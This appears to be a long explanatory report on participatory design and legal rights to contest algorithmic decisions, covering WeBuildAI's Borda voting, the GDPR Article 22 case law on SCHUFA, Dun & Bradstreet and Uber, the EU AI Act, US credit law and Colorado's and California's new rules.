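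*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype AI agent that speaks for people who can no longer take part in decisions about resuscitation. Fifteen adults in Singapore trained the agent on their preferences and agreed with 86.7% of its decisions across five imagined stages of illness. Human proxies misrepresent patients' wishes in about a third of cases, but the comparison favors the agent, which had just received each person's preferences and faced only hypothetical emergencies. Doctors in Singapore also have no legal duty to follow plans patients make in advance when deciding about resuscitation, so the agent could state a patient's preference but not veto the doctors' decision.

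### Voting on the rule

People can also help write the rule that an AI system applies to everyone. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues tried this in *WeBuildAI* (2019) with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and caterers to organisations such as food pantries. Staff had often matched donations to recipients by convenience, and 20% of recipients received 70% of the donations. Choosing the nearest recipient saves volunteers time but tends to favour wealthier areas, where many donors are.

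Lee and colleagues had donors, recipient organisations, volunteers and staff design the matching rule over a year. From earlier interviews they took the factors that people thought should count, such as distance, the poverty rate, and the time since a recipient's last donation. Each participant then compared pairs of possible recipients, and a program found the weights that best fitted that person's choices:

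score = *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + …,

where each *x* is a factor and each *β* is how much the participant cares about it. Participants could also set the points by hand, and they picked whichever model represented them better.

When a donation comes in, every participant's model ranks all the possible recipients. The system combines the rankings by the *Borda rule*. With *m* options, each model gives *m* − 1 points to its first choice, *m* − 2 to its second, and so on down to zero. Suppose three models rank three recipients:

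| Model | Nearby pantry | Shelter | Pantry in the poorest area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Recipient organisation's | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Staff member's | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The shelter ranks first, although two of the three models ranked somewhere else higher. A staff member sees the recommendations and the reasons for them, then makes the match. A participant who dislikes the match was outvoted and can see the margin.

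When applied to past donations, the collective rule spread food more fairly than the staff had, without making deliveries less efficient. Participants felt that their models represented them and thought the collective rule was fair. But the group was small: it began with 23 people, and 15 of them completed all the individual sessions.

The people who eat the food had no models of their own. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients generally knew nothing about how the deliveries worked and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff of the recipient organisations represented their interests. The missing contact details were a real obstacle. Lack of knowledge is a weaker reason for leaving them out, because the sessions were meant to help people form a view, and clients know more than any donor about which food arrives too late to use. Lee and colleagues planned to look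 for ways to include them.

Later work has taken up these techniques more often than it has given people the authority to use them. The University of Texas at Austin's *Current Projects* page lists an effort to scale up the method with an international food rescue organisation. In *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), citizens vote on the settings of a formula before it is used to divide a public budget, including how much of the money should follow individual votes. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) describes AI systems assembled from models that different people contribute, and suggests that those models could vote as they do in WeBuildAI. But the researchers ran the systems themselves and state that they did not implement collective governance. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), municipal staff mapped a public-service algorithm with ombudsmen and civil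 society groups, who were there to speak for citizens.

### Changing the result together

People who had no part in making the rule might still share control over its results. Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, define *outcome control* as the ability to appeal or modify a decision after it has been made. Their experiment tested a strong form of outcome control, in which the people affected changed the result themselves.

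In a laboratory study, 71 people in 23 groups of two to seven shared out snacks and drinks worth $1 to $5 each, which they kept. Participants entered their preferences, and an algorithm with mathematical guarantees of fairness allocated the items. They rated the result, then rated it again after seeing an explanation of the algorithm and a table of everyone's preferences and items. They could then rearrange the items, first alone and then in a group discussion, before giving a final rating.

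Explaining the algorithm's principles did not by itself make the result seem fairer. The table of preferences and items raised some people's fairness ratings and lowered others'. Outcome control consistently improved perceived fairness. Some people moved items to suit the group better, while others found that no division would please everyone.

But every group went through the stages in the same order, so the final improvement may be partly due to talking face to face, which they had not done before. The conditions were also about as favourable as possible, because everyone who could lose from a swap was in the room and nobody could lose more than a chocolate bar.

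### Where interests conflict

A rule that combines people's stated views works less well when they have a reason to misstate them. The participants in both of Lee's studies had reasons to cooperate. Suppose instead that the recipient organisation in the Borda example wants, above all, to send the food to the poorest area's pantry. It can train its model to rank the shelter last, below the nearby pantry, which is its true last choice. All three options then total 3 points, so the shelter ties with the other two instead of clearly winning.

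*Fraud detection* puts the decision-maker and the decision subject in conflict. A person's preference not to be investigated can't count for much, and a veto would end enforcement because guilty people would use it. The decision-maker can still share some information. A welfare office may have to keep its exact warning signs secret, and may need to secure records before it contacts someone. But before stopping someone's payments, it can still tell them which discrepancy it found.

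Letting the affected person supply facts matters more here than almost anywhere else. If a claimant's income doesn't match her tax return because a job ended in March, she can explain this in one phone call. The office decides whether to believe her, and she should be able to appeal if it doesn't. She may also choose minor matters, such as whether to answer in writing or in person.

The public can help set the rule without learning the warning signs. Suppose a city looking for illegal holiday rentals values catching one at 1 and puts the harm of a wrongful investigation at 0.25. By the same reasoning as for the bank's threshold, it should investigate when the probability of an illegal rental exceeds 0.25 / 1.25, or 0.20. If a panel of residents persuades the city that a wrongful investigation does as much harm as a catch does good, the threshold rises to 0.50. Residents who have received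 an investigation letter probably know more about that harm than the officials who send them.

*Organ allocation* makes decision subjects compete with each other. If one kidney suits two patients, only one can have it. Both can check their records and state preferences about their own treatment, such as whether they would accept a kidney from an older donor. Each can also refuse an offered kidney or choose dialysis instead, but neither can have a veto over the other's transplant. The group discussion that worked for snacks would be cruel here, and the patients who were present could make a deal at the expense of those who weren't.

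People can debate the rule for allocating kidneys before anyone knows who will get the next one. But patients on the waiting list already know their age and how long they have waited. If 60 of every 100 are older, a simple vote could produce a rule that gives a lot of weight to waiting time and very little to expected years of life. Including donors and members of the public, most of whom don't know whether they will ever need a transplant, would reduce the influence of that self-interest. Someone would still have to decide how many votes each group gets, and that choice may determine the result.

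### When refusing costs too much

A person can have a formal choice but no practical one, because the decision-maker usually writes the list of options and an AI system may shorten it before the person affected sees it. Di Palma and colleagues point out that a system prompted from an insurer's perspective may favour different results from one prompted from a patient's, even when the medical facts are the same. A patient who chooses freely between two treatments has not consented to the removal of a third. Di Palma and colleagues therefore want clinicians to tell patients when an AI output was a reason for selecting, excluding or prioritising an option.

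Groups can lose their say in a similar way. Since 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used a tool to score families for the risk of child maltreatment when somebody calls its hotline. According to *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), the county's documents describe early meetings with external stakeholders but name only staff, managers, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. By 2019, other researchers had recorded the views of affected families, yet no official document shows that the county received, considered or rejected them. Advocacy groups may have spoken for families, and the county may have listened without recording it, but a parent can't find out whether the county had an answer to her objection. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that people may also tire of taking part when repeated consultations lead to nothing.

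Consent is most doubtful when the decision-maker controls something the person can't do without. Suppose a welfare office lets claimants opt out of AI scoring, and 99% accept the scoring. If those who opt out wait three months for their money and the others wait two weeks, the 99% mostly reflects how few people can go three months without an income. The office could check this by publishing the waiting times and approval rates for both routes, then shortening the longer wait and seeing how many claimants still accept the scoring.

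## The right to contest in European Union law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, is the main source in European Union law of a right to contest important decisions made about a person entirely by machine. It allows organisations to make such decisions on three grounds, one of which is the person's explicit consent. Consent counts only if the person gives it freely, so a welfare office could be breaking the law if its claimants accept AI scoring only to avoid a three-month wait.

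### Article 22

*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, quotes Article 22 of the GDPR in full. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The article therefore applies only if there is a decision, automated processing alone produced it, and its effects are serious enough.

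A "right not to be subject" to something sounds like a right that a person has to invoke. The CJEU reads it as a prohibition, which an organisation can breach even if nobody complains. There are three exceptions:

- *Contract.* The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and a *controller*, meaning an organisation that determines why and how to use personal data.
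- *Law.* EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
- *Consent.* The person has explicitly agreed.

An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must offer the decision subject at least human intervention, a chance to express her point of view, and a chance to contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must guarantee the same minimum. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

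The right to contest covers decisions that a machine may lawfully make alone. If none of the exceptions applies, the decision subject has a stronger complaint, because the organisation should not have automated the decision. If a human took a meaningful part in the decision, Article 22 does not apply. Most disputes about the article therefore concern the word "solely".

### When the score is the decision

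A lender refused a loan to a German woman, called OQ in the court papers, after the credit agency SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but would not disclose which factors it used or how much each counted, on the grounds that these were trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

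The administrative court in Wiesbaden, which heard her case, saw that this could leave her unable to get the information from anyone. If the lender alone had made a decision, SCHUFA did not owe her the information that the GDPR requires about automated decisions. The lender could not provide it either, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

In December 2023 the CJEU closed this gap by ruling that calculating a score is itself a solely automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on that score. The judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was insufficient. A credit agency therefore needs one of the three exceptions for the scoring itself. The Wiesbaden court had looked for one in German law but seriously doubted that the statute on scoring was enough, because it regulates how companies use scores, not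 how agencies produce them.

Other authorities have since taken up Article 22. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, Austria's data protection authority found automated credit scoring indicators unlawful in September 2025, and a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual scores two months later. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar firm that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers.

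Suppose the bank in the loan example buys its scores from an agency, and its officers refuse 990 of every 1,000 applicants who score below 0.60. Because the score nearly always settles the case, the agency made a solely automated decision under the ruling when it gave the woman whose namesake defaulted a 0.56, even though a bank officer signed the refusal. She can ask the agency for human intervention, prove that the default was not hers, and get a new score of 0.64.

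The agency doesn't make the loan, however, so she still has to take the new score to the bank. The ruling does not settle whether the bank must reopen its refusal. That depends on whether the refusal was also a solely automated decision, a question the CJEU did not need to answer.

The CJEU was worried about a gap in legal protection when one company calculates the score and another makes the decision. If the bank does both, as in the original example, the woman would do better to argue that an officer who refuses 99% of the people below the threshold adds nothing to the decision, so the refusal itself is solely automated.

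Now suppose that the officers approve 300 of every 1,000 applicants below the threshold. The CJEU set no percentage, but Article 22 probably no longer applies, because the score leads to refusal in 70% of cases rather than almost all of them. The woman with the namesake may be one of the 700 refused, and her officer may have spent ten seconds on the file, yet she could lose her right to contest because officers used their discretion for other people. She could argue that nobody exercised any discretion in her case, but she has no easy way to prove it, because the bank holds the records of what the officer did.

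She would keep some other rights. The GDPR allows people to see their personal data and have mistakes corrected however an organisation makes its decisions, so she could have the default removed. But this would not entitle her to a new decision. The bank could delete the default, leave the refusal in place and invite her to apply again, which is little use if the flat she wanted is no longer available. The applicant with ten years of rent receipts would be worse off, because her file contains no false entry to correct.

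### A genuine right to an explanation

The GDPR's preamble mentions a right to an explanation of an automated decision, but Article 22 does not. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU found the right in Article 15, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

The case began when a mobile phone operator refused CK a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not afford it. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the assessment. The agency had already told her, among other things, that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and it went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more. It lost in October 2019, and the judgment became final. But the agency told CK nothing more, and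 when she tried to enforce the judgment, the City of Vienna decided that the agency had done enough.

The information the agency had given her, including her score, also seemed to be untrue. It indicated that her credit standing was very good, but the actual profiling had classed her as unable to pay €10 a month.

The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that people have "a genuine right to an explanation". For solely automated decisions, the main purpose of this right is to enable people to express their view and contest the decision. A company therefore has to explain concisely and intelligibly the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data to reach the result. Handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail doesn't meet this requirement.

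A bank would clearly fail this test if it told an applicant only that her score was insufficient, and it would also fail if it sent her 200 coefficients. It would probably pass if it told her that it had considered her income, employment and credit history, that a recorded default had lowered her score from 0.64 to 0.56, and that it lends at 0.60 or above. From that letter, the woman with the namesake would see at once that the default had been recorded against her by mistake.

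A counterfactual explanation that mentioned only her income might also meet the legal requirement, so the applicant should ask for a copy of her personal data in the same request, which Article 15 also allows. If the bank counted the default against her as her own debt, it can't reasonably withhold the entry on the ground that it is another woman's personal data.

The judgment provides some of the access that Freiesleben and colleagues, Huang and Grote, and Stewart want decision subjects to have. It supports a demand for the data and for an honest account of how the data led to the result. Its reasoning does not extend to a right to run altered copies of a file through the model, so a person who suspects that her age or name made the difference has to test this another way.

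### Trade secrets

SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet both relied on trade secrecy. Austrian law supported Dun & Bradstreet's position because, as a rule, it denied people access to their data if access would compromise a business or trade secret. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* reports that the CJEU found this general exclusion contrary to EU law.

Companies can still keep genuine trade secrets from the applicant. A company that considers information about an automated decision to be a trade secret must disclose it to a court or supervisory authority, according to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. The court or authority then weighs the company's interests against the person's rights, according to Stibbe's *CJEU confirms "right of explanation"*. The company can no longer end the matter by declaring its method secret, as the designer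 of the Houston teacher evaluation system did.

This arrangement works well for detecting false explanations, because an official who can see Dun & Bradstreet's actual calculation can compare it with what the agency told CK. An expert appointed by the Viennese court had proposed that CK check the explanation herself, using a list of scores from the six months before and after her own. That would have shown her how the agency treated other people, but it would also have reduced their privacy somewhat.

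This arrangement works less well when the applicant wants to argue about the method. If only the judge knows how heavily the bank counts parental leave, the applicant can't explain why that weight is unfair to her. An official who studies the formula also wouldn't notice that a default attributed to her belongs to someone else with the same name. But facts about the applicant are rarely company secrets, so she can usually check those herself while the authority checks the calculation.

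The greater obstacle in CK's case was time. She had a final judgment in October 2019, but more than five years later the courts were still working out what it required the agency to tell her, and few people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract for that long.

### Uber's deactivated drivers

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty so far under Article 22. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, 171 French Uber drivers who had lost access to their work complained through a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. The French data protection authority, CNIL, received the complaint in 2020, and the Dutch authority took over the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

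The case covers 2018 to 2022. According to the Dutch authority's account, quoted in *When the Algorithm Fires You* (Paganini, 2026), Uber used software to track how drivers drove and how customers rated them, and the software deactivated accounts automatically. Suspected fraud led to temporary deactivation. Low ratings could also lead to temporary deactivation, or to permanent deactivation if they persisted. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. A driver whose account was deactivated could no longer accept rides or earn money through Uber.

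The Dutch authority found that Uber had violated both the prohibition in Article 22 and Article 13's requirement to tell drivers enough about its automated decisions. The two violations make each other worse, because a driver who doesn't know that software blocked his account doesn't know that he can demand human intervention.

Uber rejects both the decision and the amount. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago". The board agrees that Uber has stopped the violations. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber also said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it had never automated permanent deactivations, and that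 its policies include human review and a way for drivers to dispute suspensions. It called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, citing the 126 it deactivated in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

Uber and the authority disagree about whether a human took part in permanent deactivations, and the courts will have to settle this from the records. Uber's answer on suspensions for suspected fraud is weaker. It doesn't deny that software imposed them, only that they lasted long or became permanent without human review. The remaining legal question is whether a brief suspension affects a driver significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. It probably does if driving is his only income, because he can't drive for Uber until the suspension ends.

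The figure of 126 is also incomplete, because it covers only one of the years in question and leaves out everyone whom Uber suspended for suspected fraud, for instance because its software concluded that a driver had taken a detour to raise the fare. It still gives some support to the complaint about proportionality, since the authority based the fine on Uber's turnover, not on the number of drivers. PPC Land puts the fine at about 1.85% of the company's 2025 turnover of roughly €44.5 billion, and the law allows up to 4%.

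Uber has appealed, and no court had made a final decision when the board published its summary on 8 October 2026. The company is also contesting two earlier Dutch fines that came from the same French complaint, €10 million for failing to inform drivers and €290 million for sending data outside the EU. Courts often reduce or annul large fines on appeal. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found that courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then.

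Even if the fine survives, it won't compensate any of the drivers. Sterling reports that PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation. Individual drivers have occasionally won money in court. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023) reports that in October 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay drivers €584,000 in penalties over a lack of transparency about their automated dismissals, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance.

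### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 22 leaves out the refused applicant whose loan officer exercised some real discretion. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems, could help her. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 86*, a person can demand an explanation of a decision if:

- a *deployer*, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system, made the decision on the basis of the system's output;
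- the system is a high-risk one from the list in the Act's Annex III, other than those for critical infrastructure;
- the decision has legal effects on the person or affects her to a similarly significant degree; and
- she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

Article 86 does not contain the word "solely". If a bank bases a decision on the system's output, it owes the applicant an explanation even when an officer has weighed the score against everything else in the file. Annex III includes credit scoring and uses in employment, education and migration. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, reports that under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system counts as high-risk. A bank therefore could not avoid Article 86 by adding an officer, although it might avoid Article 22 that way.

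The explanation must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. That should show the woman with the namesake that a default counted against her. But Article 86 gives her no right to a human reviewer, a hearing or a new decision, so the bank can comply by explaining the refusal clearly, even if it ignores her reply. The article also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, which leaves solely automated decisions mainly to the GDPR.

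It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Act was due to become generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but shortly before then a set of amendments known as the AI Omnibus postponed parts of it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. Those sections contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, the requirements for such systems, and the duties of the companies that provide and use them.

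The postponement does not name Article 86, which is in a different chapter. An applicant could argue that Article 86 has applied since August 2026 and that anyone can see that Annex III lists credit scoring. The bank could reply that a system becomes high-risk under Article 6, which is in the postponed part, so there are not yet any high-risk systems for Article 86 to cover. Article 6 also contains exemptions, and until it applies, nobody can say which of the listed systems are exempt. The Future of Privacy Forum and Kowalski both set out the new dates, but neither addresses this question.

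The applicant's reading follows the wording of the postponement more closely, but the bank's is more consistent with the structure of the Act. Until a court or the legislature settles the question, an applicant can reasonably cite Article 86 in her letter, but she should not rely on it alone. If her case falls under Article 22 of the GDPR, she can already enforce the GDPR's right to an explanation.

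Some people will have difficulty using Article 86 even after December 2027. Providers can assess for themselves whether a listed system is exempt, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, although systems that profile people do not qualify. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* also describes a grace period for systems already on the market, which could leave some older ones outside the rules if their design doesn't change significantly. People also need to know that an AI system played a part in a decision before they can ask about it. The Act's duty to tell them is in Article 26, which is among the postponed sections, so for now an applicant may have a right to an explanation but no right under the Act to be told that AI was used.

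### Review for platform workers

The Platform Work Directive gives people who work through apps much more specific rights. It covers decisions that automated systems support as well as those they make alone, so a driver doesn't have to prove that no human was involved. A human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. This rule applies to suspensions of any length, so the length would not have mattered had the rule applied to Uber between 2018 and 2022.

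The platform must also give the worker written reasons for such a decision, no later than the day it takes effect. The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to send a precise, reasoned written reply. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. The people who oversee the automated systems must have the authority to override them, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. This protection addresses the personal risk that can discourage reviewers from departing from a system's recommendation.

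A directive takes effect through national laws, and EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to pass them. In August, IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) reported that they were still working on these laws. A driver in a country that has missed the deadline generally can't enforce the directive against a private company, so he has to rely on the GDPR instead. Loan applicants have no equivalent directive.

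### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

While courts and regulators were giving Article 22 more force, the European Commission proposed to loosen it. Its Digital Omnibus of November 2025 had two main parts. One became the AI Omnibus, which is now law. The other would amend the GDPR and is still under negotiation.

The Commission wanted to turn Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. PPC Land reports that the text would have explicitly allowed a company to decide by automated means alone even if a human could have made the decision. At present, a loan applicant can argue that the contract exception does not apply because loan officers made these decisions for decades, so automation is not "necessary" for the contract, but that argument would fail under the Commission's wording.

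The change has some merit. A lender that handles thousands of small online applications a day can't have an officer study each one, and customers may prefer an answer in seconds. A strict reading of "necessary" might lead the lender to add an employee who approves whatever the system recommends, which would help nobody. But the proposal would also have removed a reason to keep capable people in the process, and applicants may need them when contesting a result.

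The member states appear to have dropped the proposed change to Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) went to national delegations on 20 February 2026. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, by a network of digital rights groups, reports that a draft of the first compromise no longer contained the change. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), which favours more reform, criticised the Council for seeming ready to deliver less than the Commission had proposed. According to Kowalski, a committee of the European Parliament had still not decided its position in mid-August, and further negotiations between the institutions were likely. The change could return in those talks, but the present Article 22 applies until the institutions adopt a new text.

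### No set procedure

The three laws cover different decisions and give people different things:

| | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act, Article 86 | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated ones with serious effects | Those based on a high-risk system's output, even if a human decides | Those about platform workers that automated systems make or support |
| What the person can demand | Human intervention, a chance to give her view and to contest; an explanation under Article 15 | An explanation | An explanation, a human decision on her account, and a review |
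| Time limit for a reply | One month, which the organisation can extend by two | None stated | Two weeks for a review |
| Position in early December 2026 | In force, with an amendment under negotiation | Unclear whether it has effect before December 2027 | Due in national law by 2 December |

The most serious gap is still decisions in which a human takes part but contributes little. Under European guidelines, token human involvement does not take a decision outside Article 22, and the SCHUFA ruling applies the article to an agency's score if the lender nearly always follows it. There is a wide range between those cases and a careful human decision, in which an officer reads the file quickly and usually agrees with the system. The person affected cannot see where in that range her case falls. The organisation can, but it has an incentive to overstate the officer's role to stay outside Article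 22.

Regulators could reduce this advantage by asking for figures. A bank that claims its officers make the decisions should be able to show how often they depart from the score, how long they spend on each file, and how many planted errors they catch. The Dutch authority has consulted on what counts as meaningful intervention and, in April 2026, on how organisations should explain automated decisions. The European Data Protection Board's 2027 action on recruitment will let regulators examine employers' claims in the same way, since a recruiter who reads only the top 20 of 500 ranked applications has not individually judged the other 480.

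Article 22 also does not specify who must review a contested decision, whether the reviewer must be new to the case, what evidence they must consider, whether the decision stays in effect during the review, or what standard applies to changing it. A bank could follow a good procedure, with a new reviewer and a reasoned answer, or it could return the file to the officer who refused the loan. If the officer then writes that the bank has reconsidered and stands by its decision, the applicant has to persuade a regulator or a court that they had no real chance to contest it.

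She can complain to the data protection authority free of charge, and she can sue. Both routes are slow, as OQ, CK and the French drivers found. They also suit disputes about an organisation's general practice better than a mistake in one file. A loan applicant with a deadline on a flat needs an answer in days. The Platform Work Directive requires a written reply within two weeks, which is closer to that than anything in Article 22, and little about this rule is specific to platform work. A bank could offer the same to every applicant it refuses without a change in the law.

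## Review rights in the United States and the United Kingdom

American lenders have had to follow a set procedure with deadlines since the 1970s. It applies whether an officer or a machine refused the loan, so the applicant does not have to find out which. The United States has no general federal right to contest automated decisions, but Colorado and California have their own rules, which businesses must follow from 1 January 2027. The United Kingdom has replaced its version of Article 22. Six questions apply to each law: which decisions it covers, what notice people get, what they can have corrected, who reviews the decision, by when, and who enforces the rules.

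### Reasons and disputes in American credit law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give her the specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the act, rules out two common answers as sufficient reasons: that the refusal followed the lender's internal policies, and that the applicant did not reach the qualifying score.

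To decide which reasons to list, the lender can use one method regulators accept, which is to compare the applicant, factor by factor, with people who only just qualified. Suppose those people average 25 points for credit history and 20 for income, while the woman with the namesake got 10 and 19. She is 15 points short on credit history and only one short on income, so credit history is listed first. The regulators' sample letter words this reason as "delinquent past or present credit obligations with others", and she would know at once that she has none. The method is harder to apply to a complex model that doesn't award separate points for each factor.

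If the default came from a credit reporting agency, the Fair Credit Reporting Act gives her a way to remove it. The bank must name the agency, which must give her a free copy of her report if she asks within 60 days. When she disputes the entry, the agency generally has 30 days to investigate, and it must pass the dispute to the lender that reported the debt. The agency must correct or delete anything that is wrong or that it cannot verify. She should send the lender's letter with her dispute, because the lender may otherwise check only that a borrower of that name defaulted, and confirm the entry.

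People in the United States can also sue over a false match in a credit report. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because the credit reporting agency TransUnion had marked him as a possible match for someone on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. Ramirez sued on behalf of a class of 8,185 people and won before a jury, but in 2021 the Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports TransUnion had sent to other businesses could claim damages for the false match.

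The dispute procedure corrects only the credit report. Neither act obliges the bank to reconsider its refusal once the default is removed, so she has to apply again. The procedure also doesn't cover a false entry in the bank's own customer database.

The applicant with ten years of rent receipts has a weaker but real claim. If she asks, a lender that considers her credit history must also consider information suggesting that this history misrepresents her creditworthiness. However, according to the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender must consider unreported information only if it would have considered the same kind of information from a credit agency. The lender therefore has to consider her receipts only if it considers rent payments that agencies report.

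### Colorado reverses the burden of proof

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, finance, insurance, health care and essential public services. It applies when an automated output "materially influences" the decision, meaning it is more than a trivial factor and affects the result, even if a human makes the final choice.

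Organisations must give notice that they use such a system, and a prominent public posting is enough. Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, they must describe the decision and the system's role in it in plain language. The person can then ask for a human review and have false facts corrected, though not "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". The reviewer must have the training and authority to override the decision, must consider the available primary evidence, such as the letter from the other lender, and must not default to the system's output. The statute doesn't require the reviewer to be new to the case.

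The attorney general had to write detailed rules before the law took effect. A first draft came out in August and a revised one in October. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, reports that the attorney general adopted a version on 19 November that was not yet final. Under that version, a score is presumed to have influenced the decision if the decision-maker saw it before or while deciding. An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the decision-maker had enough time, expertise and authority, and independently reviewed substantial other information.

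Under Article 22, the woman with the namesake might have to prove something that only the bank's records show, whereas in Colorado the bank would have to produce those records.

Business groups object to the presumption. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that the October draft confused correlation with causation. That draft applied the presumption when the output matched the decision, so it would apply even to a trained reviewer who had reached the same answer independently. But the presumption only determines who has to provide evidence, and a reviewer who worked independently can document that with little effort.

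Applicants have a better objection. A careful officer who relies on the false default makes the same mistake as a careless one. But if the officer spent 20 minutes on the whole file, including the default, the bank can probably rebut the presumption, and the applicant then has no right to a review under this law.

The October draft would also have required organisations to name the sources of their data. Crenshaw wanted categories such as "consumer reporting agencies" to be enough, because a large business may be unable to trace every supplier. That is a fair point about distant suppliers, but an applicant has to send her dispute to a particular agency, so she needs the name of the one that reported the default.

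Categories are not much use as reasons either. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on the October draft, the graduate student Kerry Thornhill points out that "employment information" gives a rejected job applicant nothing to investigate. If the employer says it recorded four months of relevant experience and required twelve, the applicant can check the record or dispute how the employer applied the rule. The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), rejected "internal standards or policies" as a reason but accepted "credit score and length of employment". It also required organisations to disclose any score that was a main reason, and the data behind it. A lender could instead send its federal notice with Colorado's additional information and rights attached.

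According to Staney, an organisation has to confirm a request for human review within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and AI "may not assist" in it. The ban should stop a bank from answering an appeal with a second automated refusal. Read strictly, it might also stop the reviewer from running the model on the corrected file, which is the quickest way to find out that the score should have been 0.64. The bank could avoid the problem by correcting the file and rescoring it before the review starts.

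Organisations owe people a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The lenders' trade group AFSA (2026) told the state that building a review function, with qualified staff and access to primary evidence, takes more than a few weeks, and asked for nine to twelve months after the final rules. It is reasonable to give lenders time to hire and train people, but less so to let a lender refuse reviews permanently because its system makes too many mistakes to review.

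The act's exemptions leave out many other people. Most health-care organisations are exempt from the main duties except as employers, and insurers that follow the state's insurance rules on algorithms count as complying. The act covers public benefits but excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology, so a model that sorts benefit applicants by fraud risk, as the Dutch one did, could be exempt.

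Only the attorney general can enforce the act. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, criticises both the exemptions and the lack of any right for individuals to sue. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first fiscal year, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra full-time employee. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give an organisation 60 days to fix a violation before going to court, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged the law, and Staney reports that a court order suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules.

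### California lets businesses choose

California's rules, which are regulations under its consumer privacy act, cover fewer organisations and fewer decisions. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that to be covered, a business must have annual revenue of about $28 million, handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Its system must also replace or substantially replace human decision-making. A system falls outside the rules if a human knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision.

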